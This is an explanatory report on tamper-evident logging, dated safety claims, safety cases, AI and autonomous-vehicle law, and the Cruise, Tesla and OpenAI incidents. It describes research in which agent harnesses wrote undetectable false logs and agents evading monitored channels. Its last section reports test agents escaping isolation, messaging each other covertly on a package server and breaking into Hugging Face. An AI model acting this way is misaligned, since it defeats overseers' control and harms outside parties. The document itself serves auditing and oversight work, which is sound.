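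Schneier and Kelsey also say that their method is unnecessary if the recorder has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can then send each entry there immediately. The shuttle could probably send its low-rate log, at 1 megabyte a second, over the hospital's wireless network, but not its full lidar and video data, at 1 gigabyte a second. The recorder would have to protect the full data itself.

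### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain is slow because an auditor verifying one entry has to follow the chain from that entry to a trusted hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this might require 800 megabytes of data for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million. Their prototype used a *Merkle tree* and needed 3 kilobytes.

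To build a Merkle tree over eight entries, the recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs. This gives four hashes, which it combines into two and finally into one, called the *root*. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes:

1. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. The auditor combines that result with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2.
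3. The auditor combines that result with the joint hash of entries 5 to 8, which should give the root.

This is an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to it. Proving one entry among a million takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. The lawyer can check the entry about the collision without seeing what the shuttle recorded about other patients.

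A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log begins with the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose a log had four entries yesterday and has eight today, and an auditor holds yesterday's root. The operator supplies the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with yesterday's root and should get today's root. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the result would not match today's root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify these proofs for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. By their formula, a proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

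An operator can also delete personal data without breaking a Merkle tree. If the tree covers the hash of each video clip rather than the clip itself, the operator can delete the clip after 30 days and keep the hash. An auditor can still confirm that the clip existed but can no longer find out what it showed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' permissions, applies the same idea to a hash chain. It clears the encrypted contents of old entries and records that it has done so, and the chain can still be verified.

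### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

Both proofs end by comparing two hashes, and the auditor must have received at least one of them before the operator had a reason to change the log. The operator should therefore send the latest root to an outsider at regular intervals. One hash a minute comes to about 19 kilobytes over the shuttle's ten-hour shift, and the hashes reveal practically nothing about patients. After a collision, the operator would have at most a minute to alter an entry before the outsider received a hash that covered it. The recorder could shorten that time by sending an extra hash whenever the bumper detects contact.

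One outsider isn't always enough to show that a log is unaltered, because an operator could keep two logs that agree until the collision and then differ, and show one to the regulator and the other to the lawyer. Each log would pass every internal check. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, hash chains and Merkle trees exposed such a *fork* only when the researchers compared it with hashes already stored externally. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their public logs have the same weakness. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the hashes they receive, or that the log's owner publish each one where everyone can see it. They add that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

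Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the hashes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single organisation controls. They estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheaper network linked to Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They argue that with a blockchain, the parties to a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. The shuttle's operator, hospital and regulator can agree beforehand, so a commercial timestamping service or the regulator's own server should be enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that these alternatives may be cheaper and simpler in such cases, and they did not test their system against them.

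If the operator loses or destroys the log, an outsider who holds only its hash can prove that the log existed but cannot restore its entries. Schneier and Kelsey write that cryptography can only detect deletion, and that preventing it takes physical media that nobody can overwrite, such as a paper printout. A second copy held elsewhere would also survive the loss of the original.

### False entries and events that nobody recorded

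A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the Therac-25 had used a hash chain, it would have preserved the false "no dose" display at Hamilton, and every hash would have been valid.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows, using an AI coding agent, that a false log can pass a hash-chain check. The software that connects a language model to its tools, known as a *harness*, usually also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and then made it write false logs. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14, and the hash chain verified in all 28.

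*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that strengthening a log's seal cannot reveal events that were never recorded. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and the agent's log shows two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures and any hashes stored elsewhere would be identical either way. A method that checks only these must give the same result in both cases, so it cannot justify the claim that every email was approved.

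The proof assumes that the third email left no trace in any record that the agent and the team running it don't control. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. The log may therefore be incomplete, but the mismatch doesn't show who is at fault. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends answering "undecidable" in such a case and naming the record that would settle the question.

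A claim about every action is easier to refute than to support. One email that definitely lacked approval would refute the company's claim, but to support it, an auditor needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email.

### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

The simplest way to detect missing entries is to number every entry. If the shuttle's log skips from braking command 4,117 to 4,119, one command is missing. This works only if something other than the log's writer assigns the numbers, because otherwise an operator who removes an entry can renumber the rest. For instance, the brake controller could number each command as it arrives and keep its own count.

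A log can lose entries even when nobody tampers with it. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues tested logging systems under heavy load and found that earlier ones lost between 31% and 98% of entries, while Nitro lost almost none. Numbering each event when it happens would reveal how many entries were missing, whereas a system that numbers entries only when it writes them would show no gaps.

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose numbering log entries separately at five points that an AI agent must pass through to act, such as calling the model or using a tool. A missing number would raise an alarm as soon as the next entry arrived. They note that numbering reveals omissions only on monitored channels, so an agent that finds another way to send a message would leave no gap in the numbering.

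A *heartbeat* is an entry that the recorder writes at fixed intervals even when nothing else is happening. Without heartbeats, an hour with no entries could mean that the shuttle was parked, that the recorder had failed or that someone had deleted the entries. If the recorder writes a heartbeat every 10 seconds, any interruption longer than that removes at least one, and a 3-second interruption has a 30% chance of removing one.

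An operator could write the missing heartbeats afterwards, or prepare them in advance. The outsider who receives the hashes can prevent this by sending the recorder a new random number every minute, which the next heartbeat must include. The recorder cannot have written that heartbeat before the number arrived, and the heartbeat must have existed by the time the outsider received its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that someone outside the company watch how regularly the hashes arrive, because an operator may delay one deliberately.

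Heartbeats show that the recorder was running but not that it received everything. If the cable from the brake controller came loose, the heartbeats would continue. Each heartbeat should include the latest sequence number from every channel, so that an auditor can see when a channel stops.

### Estimating missing entries from two records

Sequence numbers can't reveal events that never received a number. To find these, an auditor needs a record that someone else made. Suppose the operator's log shows 40 emergency stops in a month. The hospital's cameras cover part of the route, and the auditor finds 30 emergency stops on the video, 24 of which are also in the log.

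| | On video | Not on video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Not in the log | 6 | About 4 (estimated) | About 10 |
| Total | 30 | About 20 | About 50 |

The log contains 24 of the 30 stops on video, or 80%, with an exact 95% interval of 61% to 92%. If the two records are independent, the log should contain about the same share of all stops as of those on video. The estimated total *N* then follows from

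40/*N* = 24/30, so *N* = 40 × 30/24 = 50.

Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. The video shows six stops that are missing from the log, and by the estimate, about four more are in neither record. The ends of the interval give totals of 43 and 65, but the two records together already show 46 different stops, so the plausible range is 46 to 65.

The assumption that the two records are independent is doubtful. If the route also included an underpass with no cameras or wireless signal, the shuttle could have made another 20 emergency stops there that neither record contains. The auditor would still estimate 50 stops, but the true total would be about 70. The log would contain only 57% of them, which is outside the interval. Ten times as much video with the same proportions would narrow the interval to about 75% to 84%, but the estimate would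 still leave out the stops in the underpass.

A dishonest operator who knows where the cameras point could leave out only the stops the cameras don't cover, and the log would still match the video. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing some camera positions at random and keeping them secret from the operator.

The auditor also has to match the stops correctly. If the two clocks disagree and the auditor overlooks 3 of the 24 matches, the log appears to contain 70% of stops and the estimated total rises to 57. The auditor also needs to check the 16 logged stops without video. Most probably happened out of the cameras' sight, but if a camera was recording the place at the time and its video shows no stop, the log entry may be false.

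### Who should control the recorder

If the driving software writes the only log, a fault in the software can also damage the evidence of that fault. The shuttle's recorder should be a separate device with its own power supply that reads messages from the sensors, software and brakes. The driving software should be unable to edit or delete what the recorder has stored. Likewise, an AI agent should be unable to change its own log. The OpenAI incident discussed later raises the same concern.

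AI agents rarely have such a recorder. Dai and colleagues had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another company gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that fully qualified.

Log entries can go missing without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model's reply contains several, the harness rejects it and prompts the model again, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Researchers found tool calls missing from the logs of 19 out of 28 runs. They noticed only because they had kept a separate record of everything that passed between the harness and the model.

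Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and tested whether language models and people could tell the altered logs from the originals. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. A majority vote of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

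The second record also needs to draw on more than one source. In a further test, the researchers made a harness change a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The record of messages to the model contained the same false result as the log. A separate record of the programs the agent had run included their exit codes, which signal success or failure, and these exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. If the shuttle's recorder copied only the driving software's messages, it would record "path clear" and contain no evidence of the patient unless it also read the bumper sensor.

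An operator may control a recorder even when the software cannot. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any log that a company keeps within its own systems. Zhao treats a mail gateway run by another team in the same company as independent, which is reasonable for checking whether the agent's log is accurate but less convincing when the company is under suspicion. Dai and colleagues checked their outside record against the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and the two matched exactly. The shuttle has no model provider, but the hospital could keep the site video and the regulator could receive the hashes.

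### Which recent proposals have been tested

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 combine the techniques above. *Right to History* (2026), for example, applies the Merkle trees used for website certificates to the actions of AI agents. The proposals differ in how much evidence supports them.

| Proposal | What exists | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro, by Zhao and colleagues | Working system for computer logs in general | Almost no lost entries under heavy load |
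| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | Prototype of about 1,500 lines | Exposed every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, but only in simulated logs |
| The outside record of Dai and colleagues | Working system for coding agents | Exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of real runs |
| The conditions of Zhao | Proofs and an invented case | No test of the method |
| HANSARD, by Sardianos and colleagues | Design | No test |

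The Agent Flight Recorder's perfect score is less informative than it looks. A changed entry always gives a changed hash, so repeating the test would add little. The practical risk is that an action bypasses the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness was not one of their goals.

Dai and colleagues checked for missing and false entries by using a program to compare each log with the outside record. Anything only in the outside record counted as an omission, and anything only in the log counted as an invention or a change. The researchers fixed the rules before making the 84 runs in this set, and the check for inventions and changes raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. By the rule of three, this puts the false-alarm rate below about 4%, although the runs repeat only 14 tasks and so count as fewer than 84 independent runs.

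Fixing the rules beforehand made a difference. On an earlier set of 115 unaltered logs, the rules raised 37 false alarms even with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after reading the logs, so that result is weak evidence of how the rules would perform on new logs.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to insert false entries undetected. All 65 attempts using newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded, because the program checked only whether the outside record contained the sentence, not how many times. After the researchers changed the program to match each occurrence only once, the model failed in all 50 new attempts. But the stricter version raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness, where the original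 had raised none.

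## Recording test claims before deployment

A developer can deposit the hash of a test claim with an outside party, just as an operator can deposit the hash of a log. If the shuttle's developer does this before the first patient boards, it can't secretly change the claim after a collision.

### What to write down

The claim needs enough detail for a stranger to decide whether a later event counts against it. For the shuttle, it might contain these entries:

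| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and version | 1 October; hashes of the program, model, settings and maps |
| ODD | Mapped routes between the hospital's buildings, day and night, all year, at up to 10 kilometres per hour |
| Failure | Any contact with a person, or with anything the person is sitting in, holding or pushing |
| Coverage | Tests, failures and expected field encounters for each cell |
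| Result | No failures in 30,000 encounters; at most 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, if the tests are independent and resemble real use |
| Known gaps | All tests took place between May and September; only two involved a person lying on the ground |

The developer can keep the document private and file only its hash with the outsider. It should first add a long random number to the document. Otherwise, someone who knows the document's format could try plausible figures until one produced the matching hash. The outsider should also number each filing, because a developer could otherwise file several contradictory claims and reveal only the most convenient one after an accident.

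The developer should also file the test plan before testing starts. A shuttle that fails once in 10,000 encounters has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If the developer runs five such series and reports only the best, the chance of reporting one without a failure rises to 23%.

A lodged claim can still be false, so the developer can make it checkable by including the root of a Merkle tree covering the log of all 30,000 tests. An auditor then picks 300 tests at random and compares their recordings with the reported results. If the developer had misreported 1% of the tests, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false result.

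### Linking the claim to evidence

A safety case connects a test claim to the broader claim that the system is safe enough to use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Their method divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them.

"The shuttle is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer replaces it with the claim that the shuttle fails in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters inside its ODD. The test record is the evidence for this claim, and the rule of three is the argument. The developer must also justify using the rule of three with a *side claim*, here that the tests were independent and resembled real use.

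Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a collision in the conditions it covers. An *undercutting* defeater, such as the lack of winter tests, only weakens the support for the claim. The developer could address this gap by testing in winter or restricting winter service.

Doubts about the side claim reduce confidence in the main one. If an assessor is 95% confident in the shuttle's limit, assuming the tests resembled real use, and 90% confident that they did, overall confidence could be as low as 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such calculations as a research topic. They say assessors will often simply judge the remaining doubts insignificant, which gives an outsider less to check.

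UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case. It uses *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether the claims in the case hold in service. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it calls the claim into question even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose the shuttle's safety case also claims that the shuttle stops within half a metre of a person in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. At that limit, we would expect about five close stops in 5,000 field encounters. If the developer sets the threshold at 11, a shuttle exactly at the limit has a 1.4% chance of reaching it, while a shuttle with five times as many close stops would almost certainly reach it. A sensor that the driving software doesn't use should measure the distances, so that the count includes close stops near patients the software hasn't detected.

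### How many failures refute the claim?

Collisions are rarer than close stops, so they test the developer's claim more slowly. At the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000, the shuttle would have an average of *m* = 0.5 failures in 5,000 field encounters. The chance of *k* or more is

1 − e<sup>−*m*</sup>(1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*<sup>*k*−1</sup>/(*k* − 1)!).

The table compares a shuttle at the limit with one that fails in 1 of every 2,000 encounters, the rate that the foil blankets would cause.

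| Failures in 5,000 encounters | Chance at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39% | 92% |
| 2 or more | 9% | 71% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 46% |
| 4 or more | 0.2% | 24% |

One failure is compatible with the claim, but three or more are hard to reconcile with it. Fewer than three failures are weak evidence for the claim, because a shuttle that fails at five times the limit, or once in 2,000 encounters, would produce a result this good more than half the time. More field data would help distinguish the two failure rates. In 20,000 encounters, the chance of six or more failures is 1.7% for a shuttle at the limit and 93% for one at five times the limit.

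A single failure in the field can still leave the claim without enough support. If the field encounters and the tests involve the same software and similar conditions, the developer can pool them, which gives one failure in 35,000 encounters and raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 7,400. The original claim may still be true, but the developer can no longer make it at 95% confidence. The same failure would be strong evidence against a claim of 1 failure in a billion encounters, because at that rate the chance of any failure in 5,000 encounters is about 1 in 200,000.

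These chances assume that failures are independent. If failures always came in threes, perhaps because a fault persisted until someone restarted the software, a shuttle at the limit would have a 15% chance of three or more. Choosing which hospital to examine after seeing the results can also mislead. If 100 hospitals each had 5,000 encounters with a shuttle exactly at the limit, there would be a 77% chance that at least one had three failures. An investigator should either combine the hospitals' records or choose the hospital for some reason other than its failures.

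The hospital may still need to suspend the service after one collision, particularly if it was serious or its cause could soon recur. That decision doesn't depend on whether the collision refutes the claimed rate.

### Expanding in stages

Field results can also determine how quickly a service expands. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give a mathematical basis for the common practice of starting small and expanding after safe operation. They ask how likely the system is to get through its next period of operation without an accident. A claim about that period is easier to support than a claim of a very low failure rate over the system's whole life.

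A simplified calculation shows why caution at the start can help. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the shuttle never fails under the planned conditions, and has no view on how bad it might be otherwise. Let *θ* be that 90%, *s* the chance that a faulty shuttle would have produced the clean record so far, and *t* its chance of completing the next stage. The chance of at least one failure in the next stage is then

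(1 − *θ*)*s*(1 − *t*) / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*s*).

The assessor uses the failure rate that gives the highest chance of a shuttle passing the tests so far and then failing in the next stage. A shuttle that failed very often would already have been caught, and one that failed very rarely would probably get through the next stage too. After 5,000 encounters without a failure, with another 5,000 planned, the worst case is a shuttle that fails about once in 7,000 encounters.

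| Next stage after 5,000 clean encounters | Highest chance of a failure |
|---|---|
| 500 encounters | 0.4% |
| 5,000 encounters | 2.6% |
| 50,000 encounters | 7.3% |

Before there is any field record, the chance of failure is at most 10%. An operator can keep the chance of failure in each new stage at or below 2.6% by making it as long as all the earlier stages combined, provided no failure occurs. The stages could contain 5,000 encounters, then 10,000, then 20,000.

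Few assessors could justify 90% confidence that a machine-learning system never fails. If they are 90% confident that it fails no more than once in 100,000 encounters, a stage of 5,000 encounters adds nearly 5 percentage points of risk. The calculation also assumes that the software and conditions stay the same.

### "Nobody could have foreseen this"

Suppose the shuttle hits a patient in a foil blanket in December, and its developer says nobody could have foreseen it. We can test this defence by using records made before the accident to answer four questions.

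| Question | Possible answer for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Was the condition inside the ODD? | Yes. The ODD covers winter and excludes no clothing |
| Did the coverage table include it? | No, but the claim lists the lack of winter tests as a gap |
| Had it caused near misses? | Yes. A safety driver stopped the shuttle for patients in foil twice in November |
| Had anyone warned about it? | Yes. The lidar supplier's manual mentions reflective clothing |

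The collision counts against the claimed failure rate because foil was within the ODD, and the developer claimed that the shuttle was safe throughout the ODD, including in conditions nobody had thought of. If foil had been outside the ODD, the next question would be whether the shuttle could recognise that and stop.

The other answers concern what the developer knew or could have found out. Uber, for example, could not have used this defence after the Tempe crash, because it had trained its safety drivers for such crossings.

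If the last three answers were all no, the developer might be right that nobody could have foreseen foil in particular, but it could still have foreseen that the shuttle would meet unfamiliar things. If a Good-Turing estimate from its field trial had predicted about 600 encounters a year with new kinds of things, the developer would need to explain what the shuttle was meant to do in those encounters.

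*Hindsight bias* can easily make investigators too harsh here. In experiments published in 1975 by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how an episode had ended judged that ending more likely than people who did not, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced their judgment. The two November incidents look like obvious warnings after the accident, but at the time they may have been two of 400 alerts that month.

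One remedy is to give all 400 alerts to engineers who don't know about the accident and ask them to rank the alerts by how much they need attention. If they rank the November incidents in the first ten, the developer probably should have acted. If they rank them around 300th, the warning became clear only after the collision. The investigator should also find out how many equally strong warnings were not followed by an accident.

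### The legal risk of admitting gaps

A company's lawyers may object to the last row of the dated claim. After a winter accident, the injured patient's lawyer could use it to show a court that the developer knew it had not tested the shuttle in winter and ran it anyway. A competitor that kept no such record could claim it didn't know about the gap in its tests.

Leaving a gap in testing unrecorded would give the developer little protection, because the test log would still show that the winter tests were missing. Recording the gap also lets the developer show how it responded, such as by limiting the shuttle to walking pace until it had completed 3,000 winter encounters without a failure. If the developer recorded the gap and did nothing, the document would hurt its case, and it is hard to see why the law should prevent that.

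A stronger objection is that a voluntary system could put an honest company at a disadvantage against a rival that stays silent. Regulators can remove much of that disadvantage by requiring every developer to record the gaps in its testing. For example, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules for automated vehicles would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

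### What the law requires

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN rules require a manufacturer to submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer's safety management system is also subject to audit. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report critical and significant occurrences, which gives regulators field data to compare with the original claims.

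The rules let the manufacturer decide much of what those claims contain. Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the draft relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This flexibility suits a technology with many uses, but makes it more important for the manufacturer to set its own limits and definitions before deployment. A regulator that keeps a dated copy of the safety case can then hold the manufacturer to them.

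The US states of New York, California and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of *frontier models*, but these laws would not cover the hospital shuttle. New York and Illinois define frontier models as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their laws mainly address catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

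New York came closest to requiring this kind of record. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature first passed, required large developers to keep information on specific tests and their results for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years. The records had to be detailed enough for third parties to repeat the testing procedure.

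An amending bill, signed on 27 March 2026 according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), removed that duty when it repealed and replaced the original text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. If they redact a published document, they must keep the redacted information for five years, but this rule does not cover test records they never put in the document. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

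The amended law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception gives some protection to a developer that honestly misjudges a gap. The law would be more useful to investigators if it also required the developer to keep the tests behind the statement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law provides for reporting critical incidents and extends whistleblower protections. Neither California nor New York requires an annual independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

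From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require a large developer to hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest and whose payment does not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may forbid copying and insist that the auditor read the materials on the developer's premises. Even then, if the developer had lodged the hash of a test record earlier, the auditor could hash the record on site and compare the two hashes.

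The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. The auditor does not have to repeat the developer's tests, and the law does not expressly require the developer to keep the raw results. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, and publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, so regulators may know that an auditor found a problem without being able to read the details.

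Congress is considering a federal version. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill in the US House of Representatives, licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks, monitoring and precautions are adequate. That would go further than checking whether a developer followed its own framework, but the assessors would still need dated test records to establish what the developer knew when it released a model.

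## Three operators' accounts checked against the records

In recent incidents involving Cruise, Tesla and OpenAI, each company held almost all the evidence about its own system, so outsiders could check its account only after getting access to that evidence. They saw Cruise's because a regulator asked for it, Tesla's because part of it was still in the wreck, and OpenAI's because the company invited them to examine it.

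### Cruise and the full video

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

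The next day, Cruise described the other driver's collision to the press and said that its own car had braked aggressively to reduce the impact. Cruise did not mention the dragging, and the video it showed reporters ended before the dragging began.

The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, and only Cruise had the recording. By the morning of 3 October its staff had a video of about 45 seconds that included the dragging. They planned to play it to officials from the city, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the permits for Cruise's cars, and let the officials draw their own conclusions.

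The DMV suspended those permits on 24 October. It alleged that the video it saw on 3 October ended at the first stop, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. After learning of the dragging, it asked for the full video, which it received ten days after the meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full video at the first meeting.

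Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the crash. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. In its January 2024 report, the firm concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video to the officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept them from seeing it clearly or completely. Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead them.

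Exponent found that the car pulled over instead of staying where it was because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. An account based only on the software's classification would have been wrong even if nobody had altered the log. The video showed what had happened because it did not depend on the software's interpretation.

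The federal penalties concerned Cruise's written reports, where a poor internet connection could not explain the omission. Cruise promptly reported the crash, as NHTSA's standing order required, but left out the dragging. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete reporting and to accept closer supervision. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms.

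That admission is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent ten months earlier. Although Cruise was paying the firm, it criticized the company in other respects and reported that more than 100 people knew. But intent is a matter of judgement, and on that question prosecutors who did not work for Cruise obtained a more serious admission than the firm's findings had suggested.

What the officials saw on their screens on 3 October is still uncertain. Quinn Emanuel worked mainly from Cruise's documents and the recollections of its staff, while the DMV relied on its officials' memory of the meeting. If Cruise had sent the officials the video file beforehand, both sides would have had the same 45 seconds of video and a record of when it arrived.

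### Tesla's missing crash file

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

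McGee owned the car and was supposed to be watching the road, so Tesla was not an operator in quite the same sense as Cruise. But Tesla had designed the car's data recorder and ran the servers that received the data. It said that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. It also told the plaintiffs that it did not have the detailed data the car had recorded around the collision.

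The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs had recovered a chip from the car and asked a self-described hacker to decode it. He found that data, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged in court that it had had the data on its servers all along.

The car had deleted its own copy after sending it. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry the computer uses to find it, and the contents remain until they are overwritten. The plaintiffs were therefore lucky that the wreck still existed and that its computer had not overwritten the file. Without the chip, they would have had only Tesla's claim that the file did not exist.

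The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had concealed the file. Tesla's lawyer said that the company had believed it did not have the data, and called its handling clumsy rather than deliberate. The recovered file proves that Tesla's statement was false, but it cannot show whether the people who made the statement knew that. Determining this would require records of who searched Tesla's servers, when, and for what, which servers normally log and which Tesla also holds.

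The data supported parts of both sides' accounts of the crash. It confirmed that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, as Tesla said. The plaintiffs' expert used it to argue that Autopilot had remained active on a road where Tesla's own map data restricted its steering function, and had not warned McGee to take over before the junction.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The jury decided whether Autopilot was defective and whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately, not whether Tesla hid the file. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, but a higher court could still change the result. An appeal would concern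 the law and the conduct of the trial, and would not undo Tesla's acknowledgement that it had the data.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in

The third incident produced far more evidence than either crash. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they reached the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and left messages for one another on the same server. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

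Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and later published a technical timeline. On 26 August OpenAI published its own technical report, which covers events from May onwards and gives these dates for what its staff saw and did:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
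| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found that someone had taken control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The tests resumed with new restrictions |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its systems |
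| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI took about a week to notice. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion and told the public.

OpenAI's responders may have known more beforehand than its leaders did. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents hacked through systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. OpenAI's own dates don't quite fit that account, since responders identified the message board on 27 June. OpenAI also says that in early July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Both of OpenAI's statements can be true if the responders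 did not pass on what they had found, or if the leaders did not see why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Cruise had the same difficulty, with knowledge spread among more than 100 employees. A law firm read its messages and interviewed its staff. An outsider would need to read the June alert, the advice that followed and whatever the responders sent to their managers to check OpenAI's version. OpenAI says it engaged the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings.

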